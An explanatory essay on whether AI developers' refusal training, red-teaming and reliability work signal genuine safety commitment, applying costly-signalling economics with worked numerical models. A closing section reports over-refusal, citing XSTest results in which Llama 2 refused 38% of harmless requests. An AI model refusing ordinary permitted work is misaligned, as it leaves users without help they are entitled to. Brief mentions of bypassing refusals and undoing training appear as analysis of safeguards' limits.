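# Safety spending that pays for itself, and what it reveals about AI developers

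## What safety spending is supposed to show about a developer

Safety spending is the staff time, data and computing power an AI developer uses, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and the other leading developers train models to decline harmful requests, attack their own models before release to find weak points, and work to make answers more dependable. They tend to cite this work as proof that they care about safety, but a company that cared only about profit would do much of it too, because a well-behaved model is easier to sell and less likely to get its maker sued.

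A developer's motive for spending on safety matters because profit does not always reward safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, for instance, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. A developer that follows profit alone will therefore stop spending at a point where further spending would still prevent harm. Outsiders want to know whether a given developer would continue past that point.

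### Who wants to know, and why they cannot simply look

Regulators have to decide how much to leave to AI companies' judgment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. It expects voluntary information-sharing with the federal government to fall short as transparency becomes more costly. A government in that position relies heavily on what companies do unsupervised.

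Business customers have a narrower worry that they will inherit the faults of the model they build on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a game-theoretic study of the AI supply chain, assumes that only these downstream firms bear the losses from accidents, while the model's provider suffers no direct loss of reputation and no liability. Real providers are less protected than this, but the assumption shows why a buyer would want to know how careful the provider is in places the buyer cannot test.

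Employees want to know how seriously their company takes safety partly because they can influence its policies. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how valued staff can bargain for safer policies by threatening to quit, and can check compliance because they work there. Rival developers have the most direct stake. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that a company finds it easier to act safely when it knows its competitors are doing so. Without that knowledge, it may cut corners for fear of falling behind.

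All these people want to know whether a developer would choose safety over profit, a choice it may not have faced yet. As long as the safe course is also the profitable one, the developer's conduct can't show which it would put first. That conduct is also hard to check. Brundage notes that disclosing the information needed to show that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Some of the riskiest activity also happens out of public view. CNAS (2026) singled out companies' internal use of their own models, which may escape public scrutiny.

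Even an honest safety warning can put a developer at a disadvantage. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and can alert defenders to it. A competitor also learns from the alert that the laboratory has made progress, and may respond by making its next research investment sooner. In the model, more advanced laboratories lose more from this and withhold reports more often. A developer's silence about a hazard is therefore weak evidence that the developer does not care.

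Developers have begun to give some outsiders access to their operations. Neely (2026) reports in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that Anthropic has given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its offices and internal tools. METR can publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may require it to redact material in categories that Anthropic defines. An arrangement like this can reveal how a company handles risk today, but not what it would do if handling risk became much more expensive.

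With so little to go on, observers disagree. Experts quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) saw the two companies' warnings as a bid for public favor and for control over their own safety rules. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined a public statement against Anthropic's safety branding shortly before the company's planned share sale. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is some evidence of sincerity, since people with nothing to sell have less reason to exaggerate, but it does not show how much profit their companies would now forgo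 for safety.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and two types of developer

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer wants an able person in a demanding job and a less able person in an easier one. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her.

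Now suppose that the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. In Farrell and Rabin's numbers, a less able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easier one, while the employer gets 0 and 3. She will claim high ability, just as an able Sally would, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. If the employer thinks the two kinds of applicant are equally likely, it does best to offer everyone the easier job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one. An able Sally loses too, because she gets 0 from the easier job when she could have had 2 from the demanding one.

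A developer that declares its commitment to safety is in the second situation. Every developer would like regulators and customers to believe the declaration, whether or not it is true, and when nobody can tell which declarations are true, sincere developers suffer along with everyone else. Some safety claims may be expensive to break because a court can test them. Neely reports that eight US states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. A general promise to put safety before profit is much harder to take to court.

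To show that it is sincere, a developer needs to do something that an insincere one would not copy. A costly signal is an act from which observers can infer that an actor has some quality, because the act would cost more for an actor without it. Here the quality is a willingness to give up some profit to reduce harm from the developer's AI systems. A *safety-committed developer* has this willingness, whereas a *profit-seeking developer* spends on safety only as far as the spending raises its profit.

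A developer that cares only about profit may still invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, and each firm that uses its AI model then chooses how much to add. Accidents such as unqualified advice or toxic output damage their reputations or bring regulatory penalties. The provider and the firms invest to reduce those losses and increase their profits, not because they care about harm as such.

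Real companies mix these motives, so the two types are best read as the ends of a scale. *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, grades company behavior in steps. It classes OpenAI's delay of the full GPT-2 model in 2019 as a defensive adjustment to limit reputational or regulatory trouble. It places Google's internal ethics reviews one step higher, as compliance with mixed incentives, and Anthropic's published safety frameworks one step above that, as a way to build trust and stand out from rivals. The grades are a useful vocabulary, but whoever assigns them has to judge a company's disputed motives from outside.

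The amount a company spends does not determine its place on the scale either. Redwood Research contrasts two developers. One shares the safety advocates' concerns but is racing a competitor a year behind it, and the other has little concern and gives way only to pressure. The first may spend less than it would like, while the second may spend a lot on whatever satisfies the people pressing it. A company can also move along the scale. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how states might reassure one another about powerful AI, calls this the type shift problem: the people in charge change, and so do their aims. The same worry applies to a company whose founders were sincere.

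### Three kinds of safety work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon. The developer writes rules for what the model should and should not do, collects examples of good and bad answers, and has people or another AI model judge which answers are better. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Patell and Guest describe this use of human or AI feedback as a common way to get models to refuse. They add that users still find ways around the refusals, and that anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can undo the training cheaply. The developer pays for staff to write the rules, for data and for computing.

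In red-teaming, the developer attacks its own model before others do. Employees, hired specialists or automated programs try to draw out dangerous answers or make the model break its rules, and the developer uses what they find to fix the model or add safeguards around it. The main expenses are skilled people and the delay if a serious failure turns up close to launch. The practice is widespread. American Action Forum, a US policy institute, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have published information about their pre-release red-teaming.

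Reliability work aims to make a model accurate, predictable and faithful to instructions. Engineers test the model on tasks with known answers, gather data on its mistakes, retrain it and check that the new version can still do everything the old one could. This takes data, computing and a lot of testing. It is also very hard to tell apart from ordinary product development, since customers also pay for an assistant that follows instructions.

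### Four ways to make a signal costly

*Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the best-known attempt to apply costly signals to AI. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Axios (2023) described the report as a source of tension between the board and the chief executive, Sam Altman. CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told Axios that it is a problem if a company says "Trust me" at no cost to itself.

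The report uses a classification that Quek (2020) developed for international relations in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. He sorted costs by when the sender incurs them and whether the sender's later conduct affects them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
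| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | None | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can win back some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow |

CSET defines a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it backs down. Those costs are informative instead because a sender who did not mean what it signaled might have been unwilling to pay them.

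Reducible costs come closest to safety spending that pays for itself. A developer that invests in interpretable models spends money now and may recover it later if those models turn out to be easier to repair and sell. Quek's definition is stricter, requiring that the sender offset the cost by *keeping its word*. If a government threatens war and builds bomb shelters, the shelters make the threat more believable because they will be useful if it does go to war. Patell and Guest suggest an equivalent for promises of restraint, in which a state places assets in escrow and gets them back only if it honors the promise. Refusal training lacks the condition that makes a reducible cost convincing, because customers pay for a well-behaved model whether or not its developer would ever put safety ahead of profit.

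Audiences may be persuaded even by a cost that the sender expects to get back. Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 and then rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, the low-cost signal was no more credible than the free one, and only the high cost made a clear difference. With reducible costs, even the low-cost signal gained credibility. The experiment measured beliefs about imaginary countries, so its results may not apply to AI companies.

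CSET's evidence on companies is thin. Its cases include Anthropic's delayed release of its first Claude model, but Murdick said the company examples were still inconclusive. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments. For example, a company's finance department may regard spending as marketing even if a government official would see it as a sacrifice.

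### Telling an honest declaration from a convenient one

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers two developers that assert the same ethical commitments. One is reporting what it intends to do, and the other is telling customers and regulators what they want to hear. Rosenstock says "we can't" distinguish them, because nobody can detect an intention. Even if the people who draft a company's principles mean every word, the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because the company also responds to its market.

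Rosenstock advises looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be difficult to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot do the same. The bright skin of a poisonous frog is a weaker signal, because harmless frogs can have bright skin too. Where faking is possible, a signal can still be reliable if sending it imposes a burden that honest senders can bear. Rosenstock adds that a signal tends to lose its meaning once people reward it, because others then produce it for the reward. This may have happened to red-teaming. It may have revealed something about the companies that did it when few did, but buyers and officials have since come to expect it.

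A developer that values safety for its own sake and one that seeks only profit would act differently when safety costs money, and outsiders can look for evidence of that difference in what developers do, even without knowing their intentions. One approach is to estimate the commercial return on a piece of safety work, meaning what the work earns, and ask whether the developer gave up any profit once that return is counted. Another is to estimate the commercial baseline, which is how much safety work a profit-seeking developer in the same market position would have chosen. Nobody can observe that baseline directly, so any estimate of it is open to challenge.

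The argument against treating refusal training, red-teaming and reliability work as evidence of a developer's commitment to safety is about how strong that evidence is. A developer may be sincere even if the argument succeeds.

1. Safety spending is evidence that a developer is safety-committed only so far as a profit-seeking developer in the same market position would be less likely to spend the same.
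2. Refusal training, red-teaming and reliability work bring a commercial return, so a profit-seeking developer would also pay for them, up to the commercial baseline.
3. The refusal training, red-teaming and reliability work that the leading developers point to does not go beyond that baseline.

**Conclusion:** this work is not evidence that the leading developers are safety-committed.

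## When a cost that earns money back still reveals commitment

The first premise of that argument is an idea about job applicants from the economist Michael Spence, applied to AI developers. As in the example of Sally, the employer cannot see an applicant's ability, but here it can see how much education the applicant has. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when employers could learn about ability from education, even if education did not make anyone better at the job. He concluded that they can only if education costs productive people less than unproductive ones. If it costs everyone the same, applicants who face the same wages will all get the same amount, and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

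### Spence's condition

Spence's main example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would keep only 0.5 after the cost of 1.5 units, and so does better to skip education and earn 1. A more productive worker would keep 1.25, and so does better to study. Each group therefore does what the employer expected, and the employer has no reason to change its rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would sort the workers equally well.

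Now suppose that a unit costs 1 for both groups, that the groups are the same size, and that the employer pays 1.5, the average worth of a worker, to anyone with at least 0.4 units and 1 to anyone with less. Everybody studies, because 1.5 minus 0.4 is more than 1, so the employer learns nothing. A tougher requirement would not help, since both groups would still make the same choice. Spence noted that a job requirement like this can last indefinitely while conveying no information, because each worker who ignored it would lose money.

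By the same reasoning, a $1 billion safety budget reveals nothing about a developer's commitment if a profit-seeking developer would find it equally worthwhile. This also applies to the large testing facilities that CSET lists among sunk costs. Their price shows that the developer had the money and expected to get something for it.

Spence also considered education that does make people better at their jobs. He wrote that if it is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. In the argument against the developers, refusal training, red-teaming and reliability work are investments of this kind.

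Safety work can meet Spence's condition even though a committed developer pays the same salaries and computing bills as a profit-seeking one. Spence counted the psychological burden of studying as a cost, along with money, and he treated any enjoyment of education as a reduction in its cost. Unlike a profit-seeking developer, a committed developer values the reduction in harm from safety work for its own sake, so the work has a lower net cost for it.

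### How much each type would spend

A simple model shows how this difference affects a developer's budget. Let *s* be the amount a developer spends on safety and *R(s)* the commercial return, both in millions of dollars. The developer's profit from safety work is *R(s)* − *s*. A profit-seeking developer keeps spending until *R′(s)*, the return on the last dollar spent, falls to 1.

A safety-committed developer also places a value, *V(s)*, on the harm it prevents, measured by the profit it would give up to prevent that harm. It stops spending where *R′(s)* + *V′(s)* = 1. At that point, the last dollar spent on safety brings in less than a dollar of revenue, and preventing harm is worth the remainder to the developer.

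Suppose that *R(s)* = 20√*s* and *V(s)* = 10√*s*. These formulas are made up, but the square root is realistic in that the first dollars fix the worst problems and later ones achieve less. For the profit-seeking developer, the return on the last dollar is 10/√*s*. This equals 1 when *s* is 100, so the developer spends $100 million, earns back $200 million and nets $100 million. For the committed developer, the last dollar is worth 15/√*s* in revenue and prevented harm combined. This equals 1 when *s* is 225, so the developer spends $225 million, earns back $300 million and nets $75 million.

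The committed developer's safety work pays for itself, bringing in $300 million on $225 million of spending, a net gain of $75 million. But the developer would have netted $100 million if it had stopped after spending the first $100 million, so it gave up $25 million by continuing. The first $100 million brought in $200 million, while the next $125 million brought in only $100 million, or 80 cents on the dollar. This loss isn't visible in the total because the early spending was so profitable.

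A critic therefore cannot show that a developer lacks commitment merely by showing that its safety work made money overall. The developer cannot prove its commitment by citing the full $225 million either, because the first $100 million is the commercial baseline. Only the $125 million above that distinguishes a committed developer from a purely commercial one, and the net cost of that part is $25 million.

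Even this gives only a lower limit on how much the developer cares. In the model, the additional spending prevents harm that the committed developer values at $50 million, so it would have accepted a loss of up to that amount. An outsider who knew the accounts perfectly would learn only that it was willing to lose $25 million. This matters if the stakes grow, because a developer that gives up $25 million for safety today may not give up $25 billion when its models are worth far more. Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty between states, the power shift problem, in which a country's conduct while others can constrain it may be a poor guide to its conduct once it is far stronger.

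### Why outsiders cannot read the baseline from the budget

The baseline depends on the developer's market. A profit-seeking developer that sells mostly to banks and hospitals, which pay more for a dependable model, might have a return of 30√*s*. It would then spend $225 million, the same as the committed developer, even though it is not concerned about harm that doesn't affect its own finances.

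In the opposite case, a committed developer whose customers care little about safety, with a return of 10√*s*, will spend $100 million. The first profit-seeking developer spent the same amount, so an outsider might well rank the two as equals. But the commercial baseline in this market is only $25 million, and the committed developer has given up all the profit it could have made from safety work.

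| Developer | Commercial return | Spends | Earns back | Nets | Profit given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeking, ordinary customers | 20√*s* | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Committed, ordinary customers | 20√*s* | 225 | 300 | 75 | 25 |
| Profit-seeking, safety-minded customers | 30√*s* | 225 | 450 | 225 | 0 |
| Committed, indifferent customers | 10√*s* | 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 |

(Amounts in millions of dollars.)

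The last column would settle the matter, but outsiders can't see it. Companies report revenue as a whole, and even a developer's own finance department would struggle to work out how much of a contract's value came from its model refusing the right requests. Economists face the same problem with education. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) compares several explanations of why educated people earn more. In one, education only reveals ability. In another, it makes people more productive, and those who find it cheaper buy more of it. In a third, employers use it to ration a fixed number of good jobs. All of them predict the same pattern of schooling and pay. Spence observed that to tell them apart, we would need to know how productive people would have been with a different amount of education than they chose.

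The equivalent for a developer would be knowing what it would have earned had it spent less on safety. Nobody can observe that directly, but customers' demand for safety sometimes changes while the same people remain in charge. Suppose demand halves, so that every dollar of safety work earns half what it used to. The profit-seeking developer with safety-minded customers then cuts its safety budget from $225 million to about $56 million, while the committed developer with ordinary customers cuts its budget from $225 million to $100 million. If the commercial return disappears, the first spends nothing on safety and the second still spends $25 million.

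A budget cut is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, because both types of developer cut their budgets when safety pays less. The size of the cut is more informative. The model also gives a reason to look at safety measures that bring in no revenue. A developer motivated only by profit would spend nothing on them, so an observer can interpret the spending without knowing anything about the developer's customers.

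### When looking committed is profitable

So far nobody has rewarded either developer for its motives. Now suppose that customers, recruits or officials favor a developer they believe is committed, and that their favor is worth $36 million. A profit-seeking developer with ordinary customers can then spend $225 million, net $75 million from the work itself and gain another $36 million from its reputation. The total of $111 million is more than the $100 million it would earn by staying at its old baseline, so it will copy the committed developer.

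To stand apart, the committed developer has to spend at least $256 million, the point at which copying it no longer leaves a profit-seeking developer better off. A profit-seeking developer that spent this amount would earn back $320 million, for a net gain of $64 million. The value of the reputation would bring its total to $100 million, which it could have had without copying. The committed developer is willing to spend this much because it values the harm it prevents. Above $441 million, it would rather spend $225 million and give up the reputation. Any amount between $256 million and $441 million can therefore separate the two, just as any requirement between 1 and 2 units could separate Spence's workers.

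At $256 million, the committed developer also ends up with $100 million once its reputation is included. It has proved its sincerity and is no poorer than a profit-seeking developer that did not try to. At $225 million, it would have been $11 million richer than that developer, and observers would have had no reason to be impressed. The commercial return on safety work has to include what the developer gains from being seen to do it, which raises the commercial baseline. A more valuable reputation also takes more spending to earn honestly. If the reputation were worth $100 million, a developer would have to spend $400 million.

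Separation can fail altogether when the imitator gains more from being believed. Patell and Guest make this point about countries that want to reassure their rivals. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, because it also keeps the chance to dominate later, so it will match any sunk cost that the restrained state can bear. Something similar could happen with a developer that wanted trust in order to escape oversight. If being trusted were worth $144 million to the profit-seeking developer and still $36 million to the committed one, the profit-seeking developer would copy any budget below $484 million. The committed one would give up at $441 million, so no amount of spending would be convincing.

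Separation can also fail because no suitable act is available. Spence gave the example of education that comes only in blocks of one unit or three, where one is too cheap to sort the workers and three is too expensive for anyone. A developer that could choose only between safety programs costing $225 million and $500 million would be in the same position. Rosenstock describes this problem in AI development. Companies can send cheap signals without changing much, but expensive ones may keep them from staying competitive.

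A more likely outcome than perfect separation or perfect imitation is that only some profit-seeking developers copy the committed ones. Suppose that half of developers are committed, and that the reward depends on how confident observers are, so that a developer they think 50% likely to be committed gets half of the $36 million. If every profit-seeking developer copied the $225 million budget, observers couldn't tell the two types apart, the reward would fall to $18 million, and copying would no longer be profitable. If none did, observers would be certain that a developer with that budget was committed, and copying would be very profitable. Copying breaks even when 44% of profit-seeking developers do it. Observers who see a budget of $225 million should then think it about 69% likely that the developer is committed, which is well short of certainty but higher than the 50% they started from.

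### How far one act should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows how much an observer should learn from an act. Let *p* be the observer's initial probability that a developer is committed, *a* the share of committed developers that would perform the act, and *b* the share of profit-seeking developers that would. After seeing the act, the observer should revise the probability to *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

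An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is committed rather than profit-seeking. If the developer then does something that 95% of committed developers and 90% of profit-seeking ones would do, the observer's estimate rises to about 51%. Basic refusal training may be an act of this kind, though the percentages are only illustrative. If the act is one that 60% of committed developers and 10% of profit-seeking ones would perform, the estimate rises to about 86%. The second act is much stronger evidence, even though fewer committed developers would perform it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two shares.

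Skipping a common safety measure reveals more about a developer than taking it. In the first case, 5% of committed developers and 10% of profit-seeking ones would leave the work undone, so an observer who sees a developer skip it should lower their estimate that the developer is committed from 50% to about 33%. Rosenstock argues more generally that a signal's meaning depends as much on the messages the sender did not send as on the one it did. A developer earns almost no credit for training its models to refuse dangerous requests, but people would be right to worry about one that did not.

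Ten acts like the first would raise the estimate from 50% to about 63% if each were independent evidence, but they usually are not. Refusal training, red-teaming and reliability work all please the same customers, so a profit-seeking developer that does one is very likely to do the others. An observer who has seen one therefore learns little from the rest.

Most disputes about a developer's sincerity are about the value of *b*, the share of profit-seeking developers who would take a given step. Suppose two observers both start out thinking a developer is 50% likely to be committed, and agree that 60% of committed developers would take some expensive step. If the first thinks 10% of profit-seeking developers would also take it and the second thinks 40% would, then seeing the developer take the step will raise the first observer's estimate to 86% and the second's to 60%. They disagree about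 what the market rewards, and could settle it only by learning more about customers, courts and governments.

### Rewards that cast doubt on good deeds

Spence's workers differ in one quality, but developers differ in at least two that matter here, their concern about harm and their appetite for profit, and observers see only the combined effect. Economists have studied this problem in people who give blood, volunteer or donate to charity. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole built a model in which people have three reasons to do a good deed: they care about the cause, want the reward that comes with it, and want others to think well of them. People contribute until the cost of doing a little more equals the sum of the three motives. An observer can infer that sum from what people do, but not how much each motive added to it.

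The committed developer above uses the same rule to decide when to stop spending. Its concern about harm takes the first place in the rule, its sales take the second, and the value of its reputation takes the third.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, observers start by assuming that a person has average concern for the cause. They then adjust this estimate according to how far the person's contribution exceeds what they would expect from an average person offered the same reward. If concern for the cause and love of money are unrelated, observers should give this excess a weight of 1 / (1 + *y*²*k*²). Here *y* is the size of the reward, and *k* is the spread in people's love of money relative to the spread in their concern for the cause.

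With no reward, the weight is 1, and observers can take an unusually large contribution at face value. If people differ equally in both respects, so that *k* is 1, the weight falls to 1/2 with a reward of 1, 1/5 with a reward of 2 and 1/10 with a reward of 3. The larger the reward, the more reason observers have to attribute the same contribution to it.

In the formula, *k* would be zero if everyone valued money equally. The reward would then not obscure people's motives, because observers could subtract its effect and attribute the rest to concern for the cause. Outsiders could do the same for an AI developer if they knew how large its commercial returns from safety spending were and how strongly it responded to them. They know neither, so an unusually large safety budget may mean that a company cares more about harm or that it has spotted a better business opportunity.

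A reward can even reverse what a good deed suggests about the person who does it. Doing it at a net loss suggests that they are not greedy, but doing it once it is profitable begins to suggest that they are. Bénabou and Tirole find that this reversal can sharply reduce participation when observers are much less sure how greedy people are than how much they care about the task. It is one of their explanations for experiments in which small payments made people less willing to help. The reversal happens when the reward covers everything the person gives up, including what they could have earned in the same time. For a developer, that would include the products its safety engineers might otherwise have built.

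The more visible a good deed is, the more likely observers are to think that someone did it for show, because some people care more than others about how they look. In the model, once visibility is high, the benefit of publicity grows only with the cube root of visibility, so eight times as much attention doubles the benefit. A developer that advertises its safety work heavily may therefore reach more people while giving each of them less reason to trust its motives.

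Requiring people to take part also makes participation weaker evidence of concern. Suppose that people's concern for a cause ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and that only those above 0.5 choose to take part. Participants then have an average concern of 0.75. If a random half of the population has to take part regardless, the average among participants falls to about 0.58, and observers cannot tell who volunteered. The average among those who still stay out remains 0.25, so staying out looks as bad as before. Laws and customer contracts that require red-teaming probably make it weaker evidence of a developer's commitment in the same way.

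Bénabou and Tirole wrote about individuals, while a company's decisions mix the motives of founders, staff and investors. Their result still applies, since it requires only that observers be unsure how much each motive contributed. It supports the first premise of the argument against the developers, but it also shows how strong the third premise has to be. An outsider who cannot tell how much of a safety budget commercial returns covered cannot conclude that the budget stops at the baseline. Uncertainty about those returns should lead people back toward their original opinion of a developer, not to conclude that it is insincere. A committed developer may also avoid net costs to stay in business, and would then be hard to tell from a profit-seeking one.

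### Patience, competence and expectations of harm

Safety spending that stays within the commercial baseline can still tell outsiders useful things about a developer, even if commitment is not among them.

Safety spending that earns its money back may still show that the developer is patient. Suppose that $100 million spent on safety today will bring in $150 million in five years. A company that discounts future money at 5% a year values that return at about $118 million today. A company that discounts at 15%, because it is short of cash or its owners expect to sell soon, values it at only about $75 million. Only the first company will invest, though both may be seeking only profit.

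Customers and regulators benefit from a company's patience because a patient company has more to lose by betraying them. Spence confined his 1973 analysis to people who enter the market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signaling. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are few and well known, and they sell to the same customers year after year. A developer that plans to operate for decades may keep its safety promises to protect its future business, but this reassurance lasts only as long as the business does. Quek points out that when the cost of a signal comes due in the future, the sender may stop paying it, and the people relying on the signal have to guess whether that will happen.

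Spending now can also make a later promise easier to keep. Quek compares this to a student who takes graduate courses before applying for a doctorate, which makes the rest of the work easier to complete. Similarly, a developer that has built good testing tools for commercial reasons can better afford to run further tests that bring in no money. Because safety now costs it less, the developer is somewhat more likely to choose the safe course when the choice is close, even though its motives are no purer than before.

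A large safety budget may also be a sign of competence. In the second of Spence's explanations of schooling, people study for different lengths of time because some find it easier. Some developers are similarly better at safety work because they have more skilled researchers or better tools. If the profit-seeking developer with ordinary customers could do the same work at half the price, it would do four times as much and spend $200 million instead of $100 million. Its budget would then be close to the committed developer's. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might reasonably care more about this skill than about the developer's motives.

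The same reasoning can make a sincere but inefficient developer look uncommitted. Spence found that talented people with high schooling costs may get much less education than they would if employers could see their talent directly, and can lose a great deal of income as a result. A small laboratory with strong convictions and little money could suffer in the same way if outsiders judged commitment by the size of safety budgets.

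Safety spending can reveal how dangerous a developer believes its technology is. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that compete to build a powerful AI system and divide their computing power between performance and safety. The winner gets a prize, but a disaster wipes out the prize and imposes a further loss on each developer. Like the provider in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, these developers invest in safety to avoid losses of their own. How much performance a developer must sacrifice for safety varies, and the sacrifice can be small or absent when customers will buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

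Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. This belief is about technology and has nothing to do with altruism, but it can greatly affect spending. In one version of their model, the odds of avoiding disaster rise with the square root of the computing power that a developer devotes to safety. A developer that thinks a given amount of computing power does a third as much good as its rival supposes will need nine times as much to feel equally safe.

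Outsiders can learn from a developer's safety spending, since the developer often knows things about its models that they do not. If a company that plainly wants to make money spends far more on preventing accidents than its customers seem to demand, it may have found something worrying in its own tests. A small safety budget is less reliable evidence that the models are safe. It could mean that the developer has found little danger, or that it expects other people to bear the losses if something goes wrong.

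## What business customers pay for refusal training and reliability

Much of today's refusal training and reliability work grew out of research by people worried about AI safety. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people watched pairs of short clips of a program's behavior and picked the better one. The program learned to do what they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in a scoring rule, from about 900 choices. The researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, hoped the method would help people convey complicated goals to far more capable systems.

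Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to a product, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue a piece of text and often did that instead of what the user asked. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model would rank highly. The result, InstructGPT, came in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

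Contractors then compared the models' answers to requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers, and preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters and cost far more to run. InstructGPT's extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Even a company with no interest in safety would have been glad to pay for the extra training. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its business customers in January 2022, and trained ChatGPT, released that November, in much the same way.

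The effect on safety was more mixed. When a task required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. During training, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness, and the model had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Customers were paying mainly for a model that did what it was told, and training it to refuse some instructions took further work.

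All leading developers now give the models they sell to businesses this kind of training, so it no longer sets one supplier apart. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Anthropic also removes some material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from Claude's training data and uses other models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. Training of this kind once made the difference between a usable product and an unusable one, but its commercial return now depends on how much more customers will pay for a model that behaves somewhat better than its rivals.

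### When another refusal loses a customer

Refusal training can go too far and cause over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they look like harmful ones. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a badly trained model may refuse because of the word "kill". Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such requests for a test called *XSTest*. Llama 2, with Meta's standard instructions, flatly refused 38% of them.

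Businesses have little patience for mistaken refusals, since each one leaves a task undone or turns away one of their customers. They also disagree about what counts as a mistake. A travel agency may want its chatbot to avoid giving legal advice, while a law firm is paying for a chatbot that gives it.

Over-refusal is expensive because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a stricter setting would stop 10 more of them but wrongly refuse one in a thousand harmless requests, or about 1,000. If each wrongful refusal costs the developer $1 in lost business, the stricter setting costs $1,000. Suppose also that each harmful answer costs the developer $50 in lost business and does $500 of damage to people who are not its customers. Stopping 10 such answers saves the developer $500, so a profit-seeking developer would not adopt the stricter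 setting. A committed developer would accept the $500 net cost if it valued the outsiders' losses at more than 10 cents on the dollar.

Refusals that drive customers away could therefore be a sign of commitment or, equally, of poor engineering. Early versions of Claude had a reputation for refusing too much, and when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models made fewer unnecessary refusals. An outsider could not tell from this whether Anthropic had become better at recognizing danger or more willing to tolerate it.

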